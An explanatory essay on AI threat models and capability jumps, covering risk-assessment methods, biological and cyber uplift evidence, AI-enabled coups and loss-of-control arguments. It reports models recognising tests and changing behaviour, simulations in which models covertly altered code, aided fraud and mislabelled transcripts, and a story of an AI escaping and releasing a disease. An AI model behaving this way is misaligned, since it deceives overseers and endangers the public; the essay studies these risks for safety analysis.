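# Threat models for advanced AI and the expectation of sharp capability jumps

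## What a threat model is and how AI capability is measured

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about. It specifies who or what acts, what that actor can do, the steps from that ability to the damage, the barriers that would have to fail, and the size of the damage. In computer security the harm might be a stolen database. The harms discussed for advanced AI are much larger, such as a deliberately released disease, a long failure of the power grid, or AI systems that people can no longer switch off. Companies and governments use threat models to decide what to test for and which safeguards to pay for.

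Many threat models depend on an assumption about how fast AI will develop and spread. Some researchers expect AI capability to jump at some point, over months or even weeks. Others expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. The same chain of steps can look alarming to the first group and manageable to the second, so disagreements about a threat model are often about speed.

### Two engineering traditions

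In *Attack Trees* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrates the security half of the idea with a safe. The thief's goal, opening the safe, is the root of a tree, and the ways of reaching it are the branches. Some branches are alternatives, such as picking the lock, cutting the door or learning the combination. Others are steps that the thief has to complete together. Once each branch has a cost, the tree shows the cheapest way in. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If that person is paid more, so that the bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats instead. Blocking one attack therefore raises the cost of a break-in only to that of the next cheapest attack.

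Schneier also insisted that the tree is useless without knowledge of the attacker. Organised criminals, for example, will spend money and risk prison on attacks such as bribery that bored graduate students mostly won't attempt. He warned that the values on the branches change as attacks become easier, which matters a great deal for AI.

Safety engineers arrived at a similar structure by studying accidental machine failures. Their main method is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each sequence of failures is and how bad the result would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dates the method's first full-scope use to the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. The nuclear industry's working definition of risk is a set of triplets, R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}, where Sᵢ is what can go wrong, Lᵢ is how likely that is, and Xᵢ is what the consequences would be. The National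 Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* credits this definition to Kaplan and Garrick. Engineers find the scenarios by drawing event trees. According to the NRC's *Event tree* entry, the diagram starts with something that challenges the plant and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails, until the sequence ends in recovery or core damage. A fault tree works backward from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

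Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply these methods to AI. They say a well-formed scenario specifies the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where barriers may hold or fail, and the final harm. They reserve the term "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary who intends the damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes the same distinction because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. AI safety researchers have largely ignored this restriction and also use "threat model" for AI systems that nobody directs. In this wider usage, the actor can be a person, a group or the AI system itself.

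People often confuse threat models with scenarios, risk estimates and forecasts. A scenario is a single story, such as one in which a particular group with a grudge attacks a particular city. A threat model is the structure that many such stories share, so finding one story implausible does not refute the model. A risk estimate gives the probability of the harm and usually its size. A forecast gives a date. Someone can fully accept a threat model and still think the harm is very unlikely, or agree that a capability will arrive in 2028 but doubt that anyone could do much damage with it.

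### Four steps, multiplied out

Take an ordinary crime, with invented numbers. A gang wants to divert a $1 million payment from a company. It has to steal an employee's login, forge an invoice that matches a real supplier, get past the phone call in which the bank asks the finance director to confirm, and move the money on before anyone freezes the account. Suppose the chance of success at each step, given success at the steps before it, is 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.25. Then

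P(all four) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01

or 1% per attempt. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, times the harm. With 100 attempts a year, the bank should expect one success and a loss of $1 million. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in the year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. They probably aren't independent. Attackers learn, and Touzet and colleagues make the point with phishing, where the failure of the first hundred attempts informs the design of the next.

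The 1% also covers only one route. If the gang tries both this route and a second, unrelated one with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or about 4%.

So far the arithmetic is safe, because each figure is conditional on the steps before it. In practice an analyst may ask how often gangs in general manage each step, and multiply the answers. That goes wrong when the steps share a cause. Suppose half the gangs are skilled and half are not, with the average at each step unchanged:

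| Step | All gangs | Skilled half | Unskilled half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a login | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Forge a matching invoice | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Get past the phone call | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Move the money in time | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Product of the four | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.00005 |

The true rate across all gangs is the average of the last two products, about 4.4%. That is more than four times the figure from the first column, even though no step is easier on average. The early steps filter out most unskilled gangs, so about 97% of the gangs that reach the phone call are skilled, and 34% of callers succeed rather than 20%. Correlation can also lower the total. If a clumsy login theft alerts the bank, the later steps get harder and the real figure falls below 1%.

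Murray and colleagues model shared causes, such as attacker skill, with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which. Each shared cause is a common parent of the steps it affects. They acknowledge leaving out some dependencies, such as the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, although easier crimes presumably attract more criminals.

In the simple version, the phone call works because software cannot yet imitate the director's voice. Suppose the bank expects such software in three years and plans to replace the call in two, but the software arrives in one. For a year the call stops nobody, so its factor rises from 0.2 to 1 and the chance of a successful theft rises from 1% to 5%. If the software had arrived when expected, the bank would already have replaced the call, and the risk might not have changed. The increase in risk depends on how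 effective the lost barrier was. Losing one that let through one attempt in a hundred would multiply the risk by a hundred.

The release of a general-purpose AI system makes both problems worse at once, since the tool that imitates voices may also write better phishing messages and invoices. If the probabilities of the first two steps rise to 0.7 and 0.6 and the fourth stays the same, the product is 10.5%. If the same release also triples the number of attempts, the bank should expect about 31 thefts a year instead of one.

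### People who use AI, and AI that people do not control

AI threat models fall into two broad groups. In the first, people use AI to do harm, such as building a weapon, breaking into a network or seizing power, and the AI system works as they wish. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Some harms fit neither group well. Chin's six catastrophic risks include environmental and geopolitical ones, and other researchers use a separate category for structural or systemic damage with no single culprit.

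The division between misuse and loss of control affects what analysts can measure. Criminals and terrorists existed before AI, so an analyst can estimate how often they succeed without it and then how much it helps them. This improvement over other available tools is called *uplift*. Murray and colleagues build their method on this comparison and note that loss of control has no such baseline. The barriers also differ. A terrorist with a good plan may still fail to obtain materials or keep the plan secret. The barriers to an uncontrolled AI system are mostly tests, monitoring and the ability to shut it down, and the system might learn to get around them.

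The *Threat Model Literature Review*, published by safety researchers at DeepMind in 2022, surveys threat models in which misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues unintended ends, leads to existential catastrophe. For some of these, it separates a *development model*, which describes how people come to build the dangerous system, from a *risk model*, which describes why the system then turns harmful. This separation is useful because either model can be wrong while the other is right. For example, a risk model may be sound for a type of system that nobody ends up building.

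Multiplying probabilities can be contentious, as one entry in the review shows. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied them to get a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The DeepMind reviewers worried that this format pushes the answer down because people are reluctant to put almost 100% on anything. Lowering each of six probabilities from 95% to 85%, for example, reduces the product from 74% to 38%. Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his six claims were false.

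The catalogues of 2025 are closer to engineering. Chin traces each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In his biological case, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries, but use coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because AI has no accident record that would support precise probabilities. They acknowledge that the older methods fit AI badly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network, whose behaviour may also change with the next release. They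 class capability jumps as "known unknowns" because assessors know that a jump could happen but have no comparable history from which to judge how likely it is.

Murray and colleagues' method has a good structure but thin inputs, which limits how much trust the resulting numbers deserve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyber attack. Human experts estimated AI's effect for one scenario, language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at scale, and a single specialist reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one such reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging for the baseline figures, which rest partly on history, but less so for estimates of the effect of AI systems that do not exist yet.

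### Benchmarks, time horizons and a combined index

A threat model needs evidence about what AI systems can do, and most of it comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. It stops being useful once the best systems score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation.

Even a fresh benchmark measures only one part of the risk. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who would attack, which target they would choose and which defences stand in the way. Murray and colleagues show experts a benchmark task and ask them to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve. The experts then estimate how likely a crime group using that system would be to get through a given step of an attack. Language models used as estimators rated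 systems that saturate Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, as much less useful to attackers than the human experts did. The stated reason was that contest problems are a narrow test.

A *time horizon* expresses AI capability in units a non-specialist can picture. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, runs a system on tasks for which it knows or estimates how long a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve of the system's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that the system runs for two hours or is reliable at such work. An attacker who needed four such steps in a row, with one try at each, would succeed about 6% of the time if the steps were independent. The tasks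 are mostly software work with a clear way to score the result. They leave out most physical work, and few include an opponent who notices and responds.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, addresses saturation. No single benchmark can track progress for years, because it is too hard at first and too easy later. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared, provided that enough of them have a benchmark in common. However, a single score can hide changes in particular skills. A system could become far better at virology, the skill that matters for a threat model about biological weapons, while its overall score hardly moved. A ten-point gain also doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in danger, whether measured in attacks made possible or barriers removed.

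Developers already tie safeguards to measurements of this kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses threat modelling to find the capability level at which access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm. Tests then show whether a system is approaching that level. This works if capability rises gradually enough for tests to detect the approach. The bank in the example lost money because the software arrived before the bank had replaced the phone call, and it would have avoided the loss if the software had arrived more slowly or the warning had come earlier. People who expect AI capability to climb steadily think that test results and small incidents will give such a warning, and that institutions will use it. People who expect a leap think that the first clear evidence may come after the barriers have failed.

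## Harm by people who use AI: biological weapons, cyber attack and the seizure of power

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people who misuse it, but they have done so unevenly. In biology, they have run a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In tests of cyber attack, AI systems have taken over simulated networks from start to finish. There is a fairly good argument about the seizure of power, but no one has tested it by experiment.

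### A small group that wants a biological weapon

A few people with a grudge and little training in biology would have to complete several steps to carry out a biological attack. They would have to choose an agent, learn how to make it, obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, get the laboratory work right, and release the result so that people fall ill. They would also have to keep the plan secret throughout. Those who worry about this threat model expect AI to make the learning easier, because a chatbot can explain, plan and suggest why an experiment failed. The group would still have to buy the supplies, do the physical work and maintain secrecy themselves.

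Several biosecurity specialists who spoke to The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released sarin nerve gas on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Sarin is a chemical and doesn't spread from person to person, so the attack is a precedent more for the motive than for the method. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the few people who want to carry out such an attack seldom have deep biological expertise; the fear is that AI will supply it.

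Language models seem to help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some novices could use language models, and others had only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate. Another test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 troubleshooting questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with language models scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The novices apparently used the models well below their full capability.

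*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a laboratory. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and routinely used in laboratories. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

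On the study's main outcome, four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

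This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence about a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial tested mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before it ended.

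The result is more puzzling because the trial included o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as one of the trial's researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026). One possible reason it helped novices so little is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that text conveys badly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which is consistent with this explanation. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND later reviewed the transcripts and, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent incorrect advice.

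Which explanation is right matters for forecasts, because the next model might give better advice but wouldn't do much to help novices with poor manual skills. The cell-growing task points toward bad advice, since more than half of the internet group completed it even though experts had expected it to depend heavily on tacit skill. However, the trial tested only the laboratory work. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire anything, and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

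A trial of novices is also weak evidence about trained people with money. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it placed the model below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't check that judgement as they could a published trial. But it concerns the people whom bad advice would hinder least, because they can recognise it.

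### Marginal risk

Many alarming demonstrations of AI in biology show a chatbot answering a question that a library could also answer. Writing about openly released models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that such demonstrations prove little because they don't measure *marginal risk*, the harm that a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They criticized much of the research for skipping this comparison.

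The objection is correct that studies should measure what AI adds to the rest of the internet, and Hong and colleagues did this in a trial. Their control group could use the whole internet except AI, and the AI group did no better on the main outcome.

But the objection doesn't show that the marginal risk is small. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The computer-based results support this, since the novices without AI in that study could search as much as they liked. Small gains can also compound. A 1.4-fold gain at each of three tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three, if the gains were independent. The laboratory trial gave no sign of this, but it had only nine finishers in total, so it was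 very unlikely to detect such an effect.

Comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a growing risk, because the existing models keep improving. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes a small study that tested whether a pre-launch version of Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better than Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run privately. Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. This kind of comparison is a fair way to judge whether one more release adds risk, but it is dangerous as a general rule. If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chances by 10% over the previous one, the chances end up about 2.6 times as high, even though no single release looks like a problem. Developers should therefore also report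 how much each model helps compared with having no AI at all.

### An attacker on a computer network

A network attacker has to pick a victim and gain a first foothold, perhaps with a stolen password. The attacker then explores the network, moves from machine to machine while gaining more privileges, and reaches the systems that matter. The theft or sabotage follows, ideally before anybody notices. A criminal also has to get paid without getting caught. AI makes the technical steps in the middle easier and increasingly carries them out by itself, but attackers still have to avoid setting off the defenders' alarms, and criminals still have to launder the money.

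The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, to test the middle steps. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step path from initial access to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first completion by any model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), jointly tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

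| Model | Weights | Runs that completed all 32 steps | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | None | 11 steps |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 steps |

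Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and never finished. When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If every step had the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the number of completed runs, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. This is only an illustration, since real runs tend to stall at particular hard steps, but it shows how steady improvement on individual steps can lead to a seemingly abrupt rise in completed attacks.

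The simulation is also much easier than a real target. AISI gives the model its first foothold, and the network has no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The lack of a penalty matters because retries are inexpensive. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and a model with a 10% chance of success per try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. On a defended network, the first failed try might alert someone and ruin the remaining attempts. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network.

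Sabotage may also require dealing with industrial equipment, which AISI covers in a second range, Cooling Tower. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. The newer version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, a result AISI reported only about a month after the failure.

AI adds to the risk of cyber attacks differently from how it adds to the risk of biological weapons. Skilled people could already carry out attacks like The Last Ones, so AI adds little to what is possible. However, it lets the same number of skilled people run many more attacks, and lets many more unskilled people run one.

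### Insiders who take power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) considers how heads of state, military officials or leaders of frontier AI projects could seize power, even in an established democracy. Such people already have money and authority, but they lack enough willing helpers. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and coups fail when too many of them refuse.

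AI makes it easier to secure the cooperation needed to seize power. A leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI developer might train a system with a secret loyalty that nobody detects before a government adopts it. Or a few insiders might keep the best system to themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyber attack to gain power until they can seize control.

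Seizing power this way would still be hard. The plotters have to get the loyal system past colleagues and auditors, and a government has to hand important functions to AI, probably including some of its use of force. The plotters then have to overcome the public and the parts of the army and courts that still rely on people, and stay in power afterwards.

Nobody can test this threat model in a trial, and the argument depends on AI outperforming the best human experts in the fields a coup requires. A sceptic could fairly add that coups happen without AI and that armies are slow to adopt new technology. Still, unlike the other two models, this one covers misuse by the people who control the AI. A developer can refuse a terrorist's request or ban a hacker's account, but these safeguards do not stop the people who control them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI projects audit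 their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and give several parties access to the strongest models, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider.

### How long defenders have

All three threat models depend on timing, and the defences differ greatly in speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that in largely digital fields such as cyber security, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI systems. An AI model that finds a flaw can also help write the fix. In biology, AI may speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to patients one at a time.

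The contrast is imperfect. Somebody has to install a software fix too, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to do what a cloud company does in hours. Biology also has defences that act before anyone falls ill. RAND recommends several layers, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, including restricting access to AI tools, screening weapon precursors and detecting misuse. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. But these barriers help only if they are in place before the capability spreads.

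The most capable models are usually closed, so their developers can monitor users, block requests and withdraw a model. They can't do any of this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The delay between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026. For cyber skills, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

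Suppose defenders need one month to learn of a new capability and agree on a response. A four-month lag then leaves them three months to carry it out. A software fix that takes two months to write and install would be ready with a month to spare. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials was developed exceptionally fast, but it still took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to its first authorisation. A vaccine developed at that pace would be about eight months late, not counting the time needed to vaccinate people.

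Results on The Last Ones, a cyber range, illustrate the lag between closed and open-weight models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range, on 7 April 2026. Moonshot AI planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, which completed it once in ten attempts, by 27 July, a little under four months later. But Kimi K3 hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview. Its average of 17 steps was closer to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in early February, and measured from that release the lag was between five and six months.

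These figures can understate or overstate the time defenders have to prepare. A group may need months after open weights are released to turn a capability into harm, which would give defenders more time. But an attacker may get around a closed model's safeguards or steal the model, and then the lag offers no protection. Defenders also can't start preparing until they learn of the capability, and a developer may use a system internally for a while before telling anyone about it.

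Faster progress would give defenders more to prepare for in the same time, even if the lag stayed the same. At today's pace, a four-month lag means preparing for four months' worth of new capabilities. If progress ran three times as fast, defenders would have to prepare for a year's worth in the same period, and at ten times the pace, more than three years' worth. AI might help them design countermeasures faster, but factories and vaccination clinics would not speed up nearly as much. It is also unclear whether the lag would stay the same. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

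If open models fell further behind, defenders would have more time to prepare for terrorists and hackers, but the danger of a coup would grow because the insiders who control the strongest closed models would have a longer lead over everyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that spreading AI capability could help preserve those checks. Epoch AI puts the current gap between open and closed models at 8 ECI points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A small group with sole access to models that far ahead would have an advantage, though probably not a decisive one. If progress were ten times faster, the same four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

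## Loss of human control, sudden or gradual

Unlike harm by terrorists, criminals or coup plotters, loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm. AI systems might pursue goals that their developers never meant to give them, or take over so much human work that people's wishes no longer affect what happens. In either case, by the time people objected, they would be unable to reverse it.

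### Carlsmith's six premises

The 5% estimate mentioned earlier comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at something that brings real power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. Power helps with almost any objective. A system built to prove theorems and one built to make money would both do better with more computers and worse if somebody switched them off.

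| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, given those above |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% |
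| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The case for doubting that such systems are feasible has weakened since 2021, when language models were poor at sustained work. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes cyber tests in which Claude models worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours per session. Breaking into a computer is still a much narrower task than outmanoeuvring human opponents for years, and a sceptic can fairly say that nobody has shown AI can do the latter. However, Carlsmith's premise only requires such systems to become feasible by 2070.

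The premise that companies have an incentive to build AI systems with goals has probably held up best. The usual objection is that companies don't need such systems. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many narrow services could together do the same work. But customers will pay for a system that can take a large job and finish it unsupervised. Anthropic's filing with US securities regulators, as IBTimes UK reports, describes models that write a growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

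Carlsmith's claim about the difficulty of alignment is more contentious. Some people defend it by arguing that very few of the goals a trained system could end up with are ones we would like. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and learn nothing general, which is false. They are right that training doesn't pick a network at random, but Carlsmith doesn't need the counting argument. He only needs it to be much easier to make a system look aligned than to make it aligned, and training rewards what evaluators can see.

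There is some evidence of a gap between how developers want models to behave and how they do behave. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These settings were artificial and none of this amounts to a bid for lasting power, but it does show that present training leaves behaviour that developers don't want. Some researchers also expect ability to carry over abruptly to new situations while alignment does not, which would widen the gap.

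Companies lose money on products that don't follow instructions, so they have a reason to fix such a system before deploying it. However, they can only fix problems they notice, and they may be rushing to release before a competitor does. They also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, so withholding a product doesn't remove the danger.

Damage on the scale of $1 trillion would certainly get people's attention. They could shut systems down and use other AI systems to help. Misaligned systems with different aims might also fight each other. For these reasons, Carlsmith thought humanity would more likely than not keep its power even after such damage. The counterargument is that thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, and that hospitals, banks and armies may by then depend on the systems that people need to switch off.

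The last premise is the least disputed, though a few philosophers think AI successors might make good use of the future without us. Carlsmith allows a 5% chance of a good outcome, which seems fair because a goal that arose by accident need not include anything valuable.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. His reviewers disagreed far more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%. The six premises are useful for finding where two people disagree, but not for determining who is right.

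None of the premises mentions a capability jump. Speed mainly affects two of them, that deployed systems do great damage and that the damage grows beyond repair, because slow progress lets people learn from small failures. The other four probabilities multiply to about 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that slow progress halves the two that depend on speed, to 32.5% and 20%. The overall probability of catastrophe falls to 1.3%. If a jump instead raises both to 90%, the overall probability is 16%. The argument therefore doesn't require a jump, but on these made-up numbers catastrophe is about twelve times as likely with a jump as with slow progress.

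### One decisive moment, or none

Yudkowsky and Soares warn of a sudden AI takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than design them, so nobody can choose what the finished system will pursue. In the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, secretly gathers money and human helpers, and releases a disease.

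Their most important point is that engineers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. If the engineers get this wrong, nobody will be left to study the failure, which is how engineers normally make bridges and aircraft safe.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, objected that this argument depends on a rapid leap in ability that the book hardly defends. The objection is a good one, because if each system is only slightly more capable than one people have already run for a year, most of what they learned from the old system should apply to the new one. There would still be a first system that could overpower humans, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an untested step is unavoidable, but that step would be much less frightening if the increase in capability were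 small.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two catastrophes that can happen without a sudden jump in AI capability. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, and a company might raise its profits only on paper. The measures keep improving while the things people care about get worse, and eventually the systems are too complicated for anyone to fix. In the other, training happens to favour systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as that helps them gain influence. Then a war or some other shock causes so many of them to fail at once that people can't recover. This second catastrophe ends abruptly because society has come to depend on AI, possibly over decades.

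*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI secretly seeks influence. The machines may do exactly what their owners ask, and each decision to replace a person with a cheaper machine may be sensible. But governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that lives on income tax needs workers who earn, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work and the fighting, a state can collect its revenue from AI companies and more safely ignore its citizens, who then have less power to stop the next replacement.

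People with helpful AI advisers might see this coming and vote against it, but competition could still make it hard to prevent, because a company or country that keeps expensive humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. A better objection is that people can keep their property and legal rights after their work loses its economic value. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but still own property and vote. The objection depends on whether this would stay true if almost everyone were in their position, and there is little evidence about that. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough analogy, although some of them are democracies.

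Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyber attacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived brings it down. Bales (2025) sets out a similar idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* as three claims: AI causes several harms, the harms make each other much worse, and the total is a catastrophe. The first claim is easy to accept, but the third is much harder to support. One of Bales's examples, the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, cost £92 million, a serious loss but far short of the end of civilisation. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how strongly the harms interact, and Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to investigate.

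Bales also explicitly assumes no jump. In his model, change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, no single actor dominates the world, and AI agents don't pursue a goal without limit. He asks what could still go wrong. Someone who is sure that AI will develop gradually can therefore dismiss much of the sudden-takeover story, but still has to respond to these slower models.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

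People use "loss of control" for everything from a misbehaving chatbot to human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, try to sort this out. They place 12 scenarios from earlier work on two scales: how many people an event harms and how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. Three categories come out of this:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. It stays below the economic damage that US agencies use to mark out a national-level event.
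- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage. People can contain it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent. The example is human extinction.

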